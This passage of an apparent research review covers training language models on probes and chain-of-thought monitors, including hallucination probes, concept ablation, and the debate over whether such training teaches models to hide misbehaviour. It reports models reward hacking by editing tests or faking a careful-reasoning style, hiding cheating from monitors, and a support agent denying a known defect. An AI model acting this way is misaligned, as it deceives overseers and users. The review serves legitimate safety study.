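The handicap was needed because the model learned to retract false claims, the easier skill, before it learned to fix them. At the start of training, the model's single attempts correctly retracted 13% of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed 4%. After 60 steps, it retracted 50% and fixed under 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

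The whole run took about 360 steps. In Goodfire's announcement, Prasad and colleagues put its cost at roughly $2,500. Their paper gives a higher figure, $3,818, for computing the rewards of the first 300 steps. Both figures are far below the roughly $344,000 that the paper estimates Gemini would have cost for computing the same rewards.

Gemma itself was available as a cheaper judge, but it did badly when it had to give its opinion in words. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged claim. When Gemma selected repairs by rating them from 1 to 10, they dealt with 22% of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 34% when the reward probes selected them. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings had made it hallucinate more. These results are good evidence that activations can hold usable information that a model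 doesn't report when asked.

### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 held-out questions, RLFR cut hallucinations by 58%. That figure belongs to the trained model working together with its probes, which watch it write, stop it at suspicious claims, and pick the best of 32 repairs. The averages over three training runs break down like this:

| Setup | False claims per answer | Reduction added, in points |
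| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, writing alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained Gemma, with repairs placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after crediting successful repairs and deducting harm to true claims | 7.4 | 12.5 |

Someone using the trained weights without the probes would get only the 10 points. These are a side effect, since training rewarded only the repairs, not the original answers.

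The 35 points come from the effect of repairs on what the model writes afterward. In an answer about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model mentioned a raid on a logging operation, stopped to check, and wrote that the government had in fact seized company records. After a correction like this, the model is less likely to build further claims on the mistake, and it may become more careful in general. The remaining 12.5 points come directly from repairing the mistaken claims.

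Much of the gain comes from the monitoring and repair system around the model. With the same monitoring and its own clumsier repairs, the untrained Gemma already reaches about 31% overall, and about 25 of those points come from placing the repairs in the text. Training raises the total to 58%. The trained model also reaches 31% without placing repairs in the text, but 21 of those points come from repairs recorded separately, which a reader of the answer wouldn't see.

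Reinforcement learning added a benefit beyond simple imitation. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the labeled repairs and tested it in the same setup. In the only such run they evaluated, the reduction was 39%, and the model's unaided writing didn't improve.

After training, the model made about as many checkable claims per answer when writing alone (63.4) as it had before (63.6), so it didn't get its result by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

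The repairs can also make answers worse. In the *Silverthorne* answer, the model later said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it said. A bad repair derailed about 3% of answers. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model kept the claim 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The model earns no reward for keeping a claim, so training taught it to abandon flagged claims even when they were true. This affects about one true claim per answer.

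### Did the probes still work afterwards?

Goodfire also claims, more ambitiously, that training on the probes didn't ruin them. The monitoring probes caught 62% of the false claims before training and 61% afterwards, when reading the trained model's own activations. When the reward probes were used to pick the best of 32 repairs, their choices were about equally good whether they read the trained model or the frozen original. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behavior was easier than evading the probes, as Nanda's argument would predict, though they allow that more training might change this.

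The monitoring result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitoring probes only chose which claims to send for repair, and their scores never entered the reward. Training did put pressure on the reward probes, but the test shows only that they still ranked repairs usefully. A probe can still rank examples correctly after its scores have lost their calibration. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model to bluff, using a probe that separates questions with a derivable answer from those without one. In ten runs that collapsed, a probe fitted to the original model still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92 to 99% of pairs, but its average score for underivable questions had drifted above the cutoff, into the range that means "derivable". This happened even though training had not used the probe as a reward.

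There are other reasons to be cautious about RLFR. The evidence covers one model and one task, and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the results, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could look like success, although Prasad and colleagues also audited samples by hand. They work for Goodfire, which has a stake in the answer. The company had recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion when McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam discussed the work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The two agreed that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used in the most capable models yet.

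A later Goodfire study tried internal signals on a wider range of behaviors. Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits, such as overconfidence and forced cheerfulness, in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama-3.1-8B, then subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. If c is the probability a classifier gives to the trait and the score s is roughly log c, the best solution to the training problem changes from π₀ · exp(r/β) to

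π₀ · exp(r/β) · c^(−λ/β)

so the model no longer gains by showing the trait. This and two other interventions, steering the activations and inoculation prompting, made the planted traits much less common, by amounts that varied with the trait. But these were traits that the researchers had put there themselves and knew to look for.

### Taking a concept away during training

Developers can also use a model's internals in training without basing rewards on readings of them. Helena Casademunt and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to deal with emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security holes may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that the training examples share a malicious persona, which the model learns along with the coding habit.

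In CAFT, researchers first look for directions in the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept. Then, on every pass during fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activations that lies along such a direction:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the vector of activations and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Relying on the persona along that direction can't reduce the loss, because it is unavailable there, so the model has to fit the examples some other way. The subtraction stops when training ends. The reward doesn't include a probe score, so training doesn't optimize the model for one, though the model can still learn to represent the persona along a different direction.

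*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the method it proposes. The main result comes from a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced that to 0.5% when it used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It also weakened the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, writing insecure code, as the share of vulnerable completions fell from 93.9% to 84.8%. A version of CAFT based on sparse autoencoders left 2.4% of answers misaligned.

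CAFT has been less effective elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that CAFT modestly reduced the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, but substantial bias remained in every model.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran something like a test of McGrath's warning. They used labeled answers to find a direction for misalignment and removed it from the gradient instead of the activations. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned. After two passes the figure was back to 3.3%, because the model had learned new directions for the persona.

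Their own method, GRASP, also removes part of the gradient, but the problem didn't return. GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, finds the dominant pattern in how each set of weights changed, and throws that model away. It then fine-tunes again and blocks further change along the pattern. If u and v are the output and input directions of the pattern, each gradient G becomes

G′ = G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

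where ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of G lies along the pattern. After three passes, none of the answers was misaligned, and the model still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time. So blocking a lesson can work, at least for three passes, if the block fits what training is really changing. A direction that merely tells good answers from bad ones didn't fit well enough.

### What the probe has to capture

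Critics similarly expect a probe used in the reward to stay accurate during training only where it captures what drives the behavior. A probe learns whatever pattern goes with the property it is meant to detect in its own training data, and that pattern may be a side effect, such as a style of writing. If the model can produce the side effect without the property, doing so is the easiest way to get a high reward, even though it isn't what the developers want.

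In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Their probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and ranked correct attempts above incorrect ones in 98% of pairs. Using the probe to choose among 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction did. The probe could detect correct attempts without having found anything the model used to get answers right.

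Once the probe's score became the only reward, it rose from 0.45 to 0.99 on the training problems within 100 steps, while the score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

The model had learned the style of careful reasoning. In a second run, which started from a less trained version of the model, every attempt came to contain at least three stock features of that style, such as the phrase "step by step" or a claim to have verified the result. Only 15% of attempts contained that many in the model that supplied the probe's training data, where the style was correlated with correct answers. One attempt to reach 25 offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

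This experiment used a small model and one kind of puzzle, and the copy of the model that the probe read was updated during training, whereas Goodfire's copy stayed fixed. Still, an accurate probe isn't enough. The probe's design also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes that averaged over a response or read only its last token were sensitive to length and stopped working as responses grew longer during training.

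RLFR fared better on this point. Fact checks by Gemini, using the web, showed that the model's repairs had improved, so higher probe scores went with better corrections over those 360 steps. It is less clear what the reward probes respond to. Prasad and colleagues found that the probes weighted names and relations in successful corrections but punctuation in a failed one. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the probes track truth closely enough to stay reliable as rewards over a longer run.

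Yeung and Ramaswamy found a way to keep their probe in the reward without the collapse. They multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1, and accuracy held steady. But this method requires an exact checker, and developers use probes mostly for tasks that don't have one.

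## The view that explanations should be kept out of training

When no exact checker exists, a probe or a chain of thought may be developers' only evidence of misbehavior. Some researchers therefore want to keep explanations out of training. Most of them accept that training on an explanation can improve a model, but they object that developers can then no longer use the explanation to tell whether the model really improved.

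When the coding model plans to edit a failing test, its chain of thought may mention the plan, because training has never penalized it for mentioning such plans. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument about reasoning models in general in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training shapes the reasoning only through its effect on that answer. The reasoning can then contain things that the reward discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Reasoning that older models wrote when prompted is less trustworthy, because training had pushed all their text toward looking helpful and harmless.

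Korbak and colleagues also explain why a dangerous plan might have to appear in the text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A long enough series of reasoning steps doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier tasks, a model may write out reasoning it doesn't need to, and training could remove this tendency without hurting performance much. Even on hard tasks, it might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

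### What training does to a test

The researcher Matt MacDermott has a toy example of what a developer loses by training on a test, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of the models they produce are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the developer intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer throws away every model that fails, the chance that a surviving model is aligned is

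P(aligned | pass) = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

where a is the share of models that are aligned before the test, t is the share of aligned models that pass, and f is the share of misaligned models that pass. With a = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the answer is 50%. Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, and the test is easy to fool. Misaligned models learn to pass as often as aligned ones, and the chance falls back to 10%.

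In the example, MacDermott assumes that training doesn't change *a*. Nanda argues that a model may find good behavior easier to learn than evasion, in which case training on a good detector could raise *a*. If training raised *a* to 60%, the developer would do better than by discarding the models that fail the test, even if every model then passed. But every model might also pass if *a* were still 10%, and the developer couldn't tell from the test which had happened.

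### A recommendation and a ban

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) formally recommended that developers not put strong optimization pressure directly on the chain of thought of their most capable models. The recommendation followed experiments in which a penalized model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Light pressure had made models more capable and better behaved, but OpenAI urged extreme caution even then, warning that developers would find it hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intentions.

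Baker and colleagues, who ran those experiments, use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by keeping explanations out of training. The model improves less, and its reasoning may be unfit for customers to read. OpenAI suggests having a second model summarize or clean up the reasoning for customers, so that nobody has to train the original model to make its reasoning presentable. OpenAI researchers have since also used the term for the extra computation needed to run a smaller model that reasons at greater length, and so more legibly to a monitor, in place of a larger one.

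Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turns the recommendation into a ban. He argues that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what their techniques for studying that method reveal. He quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

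Mowshowitz counts it as pressure even when a monitor catches the coding model exploiting a badly written test and the developer only fixes the test, because over many such fixes the cheats that remain will be the ones the monitor can't see. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz also does not think that updating the monitor during training would help much. Yet he advises developers to use the pressure that comes from such readings "wisely", so his rule on indirect uses is closer to a limit than a ban.

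He thinks accepting the monitorability tax is in a developer's own interest, since customers would pay several times as much for important work that is 10% more reliable. But some of the benefit of a safe model goes to people other than its developer, so he expects companies to accept less of the tax than they should. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic. He expects researchers to find ways of reasoning that work better than readable text, and companies to adopt them to avoid falling behind competitors.

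Korbak and colleagues' paper has about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Nanda and Kokotajlo. They want developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release, but they don't ask for a ban on supervising the reasoning. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. But if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer could reasonably accept the loss. They warn that an unconditional promise to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out useful safety methods.

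### Keeping something back

Kokotajlo's rule is narrower than Mowshowitz's. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he says that, like Nanda, he sees no strong reason in principle to train on behavior but not on the chain of thought. He mainly wants developers to keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and never to train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for this test, but he would accept others and would ideally keep several.

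Under this rule, a developer could put a probe for tampering in the coding model's reward and leave its chain of thought alone. Mowshowitz would forbid that. It is hard to decide which readings count as similar, because two readings may miss the same cases, or training against one may degrade the other unnoticed. In MacDermott's example, suppose that training against the probe leaves *a* at 10% but raises the share of misaligned models that pass the separate chain-of-thought monitor from 10% to 50%. A model that passes the monitor then has a 17% chance of being aligned, down from 50%. The developer would have to measure that effect to know how useful the monitor still was.

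In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda makes a similar distinction between frozen and refitted probes. If a developer trains against a frozen probe, a new probe fitted afterwards will probably still work. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, training may push the model toward activations that no probe can read. Unfortunately, he adds, refitting would probably also make the method work better, so developers would have a reason to do it.

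### Who has to show harm

In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen says he expects developers to adopt any method that helps with capabilities or products unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. He writes that Anthropic at first optimized its models' chains of thought, and that it took a whole paper from OpenAI to make the case against doing so. OpenAI itself still uses deliberative alignment, which includes training a model on examples of reasoning about written safety rules. Schoen objects that the company has not shown that this avoids obfuscation.

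Some thin evidence supports his worry. In the discussion of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a critic who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that their reasoning had fewer odd strings of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", than the released model's. The critic conceded that this doesn't prove that training on examples of reasoning has to make it less legible, but complained that OpenAI had used the method despite visible damage to the reasoning.

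Nanda replies that showing obfuscation is easy, and that if a company like Goodfire never checked for it, someone else would. He says critics would have to show more than that, either that the method fails at its job or that it breaks a tool people need. He doubts that developers of the most capable models will use internals in training soon, because adapting their training systems would be a "massive pain". Another participant estimated that the changes would take a few days at most, and Nanda granted that adding a probe's score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying". If the lower estimate is right, a company could adopt a published method well before outsiders had tested it, and outsiders rarely get to examine how the largest models are trained. Schoen's argument therefore better supports requiring a check before a method is used than discouraging research on it.

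### Is the rule consistent, and is it worth the cost?

Nanda calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" to ban only training on internals, since all training optimizes some proxy. Schoen answers that developers who train on behavior can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears from view, they have nothing deeper left to check.

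That is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it only justifies protecting the last independent reading, as Kokotajlo's rule does. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, avoids the charge because he opposes optimizing even a model's outputs against a detector of misbehavior, since this also rewards bad behavior that looks good. His position would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models behave well. He would rather write the desired goals directly into a model's internals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

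Nanda also points out that interpretability includes many techniques. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a more complex probe may still work, as may an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One reply predicted the opposite for reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to think in ways that many probes miss. Another comment noted that the reward models long used in training are essentially probes on a network's last layer, and that they don't seem to have done interpretability serious harm. Only experiments can settle whether other probes would keep working. Having other monitors helps less with the chain of thought, because if training moves the incriminating reasoning out of the text and into the activations, no monitor that reads the text will find it.

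Another question is whether the evidence is good enough to be worth protecting. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector based on model internals, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, as experimental. The chain of thought has a better record. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote things like "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that monitorability is enough for most practical purposes, even without faithfulness. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agrees that developers should probably not optimize against the chain of thought, warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out. Mowshowitz likewise tells developers to plan for capable models that don't trust their scratchpads to be private. Keeping the reasoning out of the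 reward therefore removes only one of the reasons a model might hide it.

The rule may also prevent developers from making models safer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a model may not learn to reason well in high-stakes situations if its training never includes anything close to them. The essay compares this to raising a child, since parents don't usually stop teaching good behavior so that they can run a fair test later, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A critic replied that developers need a held-out test to find out whether their teaching is producing good behavior or hidden misbehavior. The case for training is stronger for faults that people can see in the finished work, such as sloppy code, because they can check the result without the explanation. It is much weaker for scheming, where a model conceals its aims, and the essay recommends that developers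 who catch a model scheming should probably not release it.

### What developers have committed to

The joint paper's authors include several Google DeepMind researchers, among them co-founder Shane Legg, but all the authors signed for themselves and not for their employers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes the largest developers. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a valuable layer of defense but cautions that the written reasoning may not perfectly reflect a model's computation.

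When OpenAI published its recommendation in 2025, the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote that Anthropic had stated the same policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several later breaches of that policy. It adds that preserving monitorability was not a top priority at Anthropic, whose risk report relied little on it.

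OpenAI has the clearest commitment to keeping explanations out of training. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) sets out ways to measure whether monitoring still works. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, credits OpenAI's staff with considerable effort to keep the reasoning out of the reward, although OpenAI too has graded some of it by accident.

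Even so, the protection is getting weaker. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who treats chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's primary bet but writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Monitoring works substantially less well on OpenAI's Astra than on its earlier model Sol, because Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. As models need written reasoning less, dangerous plans become less likely to appear in it, even if no developer ever trains on it.

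## The view that models should be trained to explain themselves faithfully

Keeping explanations out of training only preserves the faithfulness they already have, which is often low. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model calculate several times that an answer was 24, notice that it kept writing 48, and submit 48 anyway because 48 earned the reward. An earlier Claude model reached the fraction 27903/32768 in a competition problem, then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorized it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) collects these and other published cases in which a model's reasoning supports one result and its output gives another.

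People who hold the fourth view want training to reward agreement between what a model does and what its explanation would lead a reader to expect. A model can then earn as much reward for truthfully admitting that it cheated as for truthfully describing honest work. Rewarding explanations that please readers would only make them more plausible. Four methods published since December 2025 try to reward or teach agreement, and each defines it differently.

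### Reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues want a model's chain of thought to carry as much information as possible about its output. They measure this with the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O once the prompt X is known.

Their toy example fits the coding model with the failing date test. Suppose its reasoning either describes a plan to cheat or reads like ordinary problem-solving, and its code either edits the test or repairs the parser. Here are three ways the combinations could be distributed:

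| Reasoning | Code | Unrelated | Matching | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans to cheat | Edits the test | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Plans to cheat | Repairs the parser | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ordinary | Edits the test | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ordinary | Repairs the parser | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mutual information | | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the "unrelated" column, the reasoning doesn't help a reader guess what the code does. In the "matching" column, it tells the reader what the code does, which is worth one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The "reversed" column also scores one bit, although the reasoning there means the opposite of what it says. Mutual information measures only how well one thing predicts another, so the method needs something else to ensure that the reasoning means what it says.

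To turn this into a reward, Anwar and colleagues have the model attempt each prompt several times. They then compute how probable each output is after its own chain of thought and after the chains of thought from the other attempts:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the model, zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of attempt i, n is the number of attempts, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first repairs the parser. If that repair has a probability of 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the second's, the average is 0.5. The reward before dividing by length is then log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both attempts had begun with the same vague remark about looking at the code, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

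Two additions shape the training. Within each group of attempts, all rewards above the 75th percentile count as equal, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A constraint also limits how far the model may drift from its starting point in what it outputs after a given chain of thought:

maximize R(θ) subject to D( π_θ(o | x, z) ‖ π_ref(o | x, z) ) ≤ ε

R is the reward with the cap applied, π_ref is the starting model, D is the χ² divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, and ε is the permitted difference. The constraint discourages giving old words new meanings, as a private code would. If "I'll repair the parser" led to a repair before training, it should still lead to one afterwards.

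The reward uses no labels for good or bad behavior and no verdicts from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers can't list in advance every behavior they will want to catch, and that training without a monitor's verdicts gives the model no particular monitor to evade. They concede that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. The method also puts direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids. Anwar and colleagues see it as an extension of the current practice of protecting the chain of thought, since protection alone can't restore information that other training has removed.

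### Three damaged models and some sound ones

The main experiments started with models whose reasoning had become less informative for three different reasons.

| Model and source of the damage | Measure | Damaged | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to reason briefly | Monitorability on science questions, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained under a monitor on coding tasks | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
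| | Cheating attempts that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a support agent, trained on documents about hiding product defects | Answers that deny a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first experiment, another language model rated how completely and legibly the reasoning covered what the answer needed. The original model had scored 3.79. Retraining recovered 56% of the loss in score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics. After milder compression, retraining under the looser setting of the constraint recovered 54% to 79% but gave up most of the reduction in length. The paper's summary says retraining recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability in the three damaged models, which is a generous description of the results for this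 model.

The coding model improved mainly because it cheated less. The share of attempts that passed all the tests, including hidden ones, rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but also flagged 20% of honest attempts, and only 20.7% of attempts passed all the tests.

Anwar and colleagues call these two kinds of improvement replacement and revelation. The date-parsing model could start repairing the parser, with reasoning to match (replacement), or it could keep editing the test and admit it (revelation). The training objective doesn't favor either. Which one training produces depends on what the starting model can already do, so a developer who uses the method to fix the explanation may also change the behavior.

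The support agent changed in both ways. One customer asked whether the company had identified a privacy leak in a product's firmware. The damaged model reasoned that no public advisory existed and answered "no", although it had an internal report confirming the leak. After retraining, it cited the report and answered "yes". The result is less settled than the averages suggest, because denials fell to 14% after 500 training steps but were back at about 25% after 700, and runs differed widely.

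The gains were smaller but fairly consistent on undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors predict from partial reasoning whether the model's response would be safe. The better of two monitors improved from 64% to 75% on the first set, from 68% to 73% on the second and from 65% to 70% on the third. Guessing gives 50%. A probe on the activations also improved on all three sets. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third.

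Some of this may come from longer reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B got the same training without prior damage, its monitorability score rose only from 3.79 to 3.84, while its median reasoning grew from 881 to 1,269 tokens. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone can also improve monitorability, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which links the gains to less varied responses. Those gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. A model given the same amount of ordinary training would therefore be a useful comparison.

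### Predicting the answer without producing it

A chain of thought can predict an output without causing it. For example, the coding model's choice to edit the test might be fixed before it writes anything, and the chain of thought might then only report that choice. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper that introduced the mutual-information reward, acknowledges this. It proves that some mutual information between the chain of thought and the output is necessary, but not sufficient, for the chain of thought to help a monitor. It also notes that this mutual information can come from an after-the-fact explanation or from excerpts of the output in the chain of thought.

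In the extreme case, the model could write its whole answer into the reasoning and then repeat it. The earlier paper reports that this didn't happen. It conjectures that this is because language models tend to reason step by step, and because the output isn't fully determined while the model is still reasoning, so there is no fixed answer to copy. The second reason wouldn't apply to easy questions, where the answer may be determined from the start.

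Anwar and colleagues have better evidence from their coding experiment, in which they swapped reasoning between models. The damaged model solved 12% of the problems with its own reasoning. When it continued from the retrained model's reasoning, it solved 47.6%, about as many as the retrained model itself (48.2%). The retrained model solved only 10.8% when given the damaged model's reasoning. So the code depended on the written reasoning, at least in this small model on short programming problems.

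Anwar and colleagues also looked for stretches of reasoning that change the model's answer. They cut a chain of thought off at successive points, had the model continue many times from each, and counted a stretch as consequential if including it very probably shifted the chance of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. On ethical dilemmas with a prompt that nudged the model toward one answer, training raised the share of chains with at least one such stretch from 24% to 32%. Without the nudge, the share rose from 15% to 18%, which could be chance. In both cases the chains roughly doubled in length, so consequential stretches became rarer per sentence. For the model trained to reason briefly, they also became more common per sentence, which length can't explain. After training, most chains of thought in these tests still had no consequential stretch. Anwar and colleagues aim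 for monitorability, which they describe as weaker than complete faithfulness.

Models can also game the mutual-information score. The earlier paper reports that models exploited flaws in the estimate, making training unstable, and that suitable limits on drift largely solved this. A harder problem is that the model computes the score with its own probabilities, so reasoning in a code that only the model understands would score well. The paper found anecdotal signs of such a code in one experiment and proposes having a different model compute the probabilities in future. The constraint in *Monitorability Is Trainable* partly addresses this problem. A new code would violate the constraint by changing which outputs follow which words, but a code that the starting model already used would not.

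Changing the strength of that limit can even reverse an effect of training. In an experiment in the earlier paper, 11.8% of Qwen3-32B's chains of thought before training mentioned that it was probably being tested. The rate fell to 7.2% after training with a weak limit but rose to 28.1% after training with a strong one. The paper leaves open whether training made the model mention suspicions it already had or changed how often it had them.

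Critics also worry about how developers would use such a repair. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a post about banning reasoning that people can't read, predicts that companies would rather "fix" monitorability with a little fine-tuning than repeat an expensive training run. The tests they would rely on cover a few behaviors researchers already know to look for, while an untouched chain of thought can show things nobody thought to test. Anwar and colleagues designed their reward with unknown behaviors in mind, but their experiments also measure known ones, mostly in models they deliberately damaged. They leave naturally occurring failures in stronger models to future work.

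### Mentioning what changed the answer

Mutual information concerns whether the reasoning reveals the output, whereas Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for naming something that influenced its answer. They insert a word or hint into a question and see whether the answer changes. In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If adding the word had not changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

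Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The model earns a reward of 1 when I and M are equal, and 0 when they differ. To evaluate the result, Cheah and colleagues use a score called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. For two yes-or-no quantities it equals

φ = (a·d − b·c) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

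where a counts the influential insertions that the explanation mentions, b the influential ones it omits, c the harmless ones it mentions and d the harmless ones it omits. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no relationship. The test data contain equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets no credit.

They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which scored close to zero before training. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to 0.664 and 0.607 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and to 0.536 and 0.404 for random inserted words. If a model made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.664 would mean that 83% of its explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the hint. The best score on question sets not used in training was 0.691.

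The scores for hints need confirmation. In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The paper reports the same scores for that task, 0.664 and 0.607, with the same best score of 0.691 on unfamiliar questions. Two methods are unlikely to produce identical results on two tasks, so one set may be a copying error. The scores for random words differ between the experiments, though.

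Fine-tuning also made the models much better at detecting which insertions had changed their answers. More surprisingly, when asked to explain themselves, they still gave generic accounts and often denied the influence. A developer who trained the coding model to recognize when an editable test had influenced it therefore couldn't assume that it would disclose this. Cheah and colleagues had to reward disclosure separately.

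Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on hints, which Cheah and colleagues took as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. Training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The models didn't copy more of the question into their explanations to ensure a match. But they did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, since saying less lowers the risk of naming the wrong thing. The researchers accept this as a drawback, because a short explanation may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

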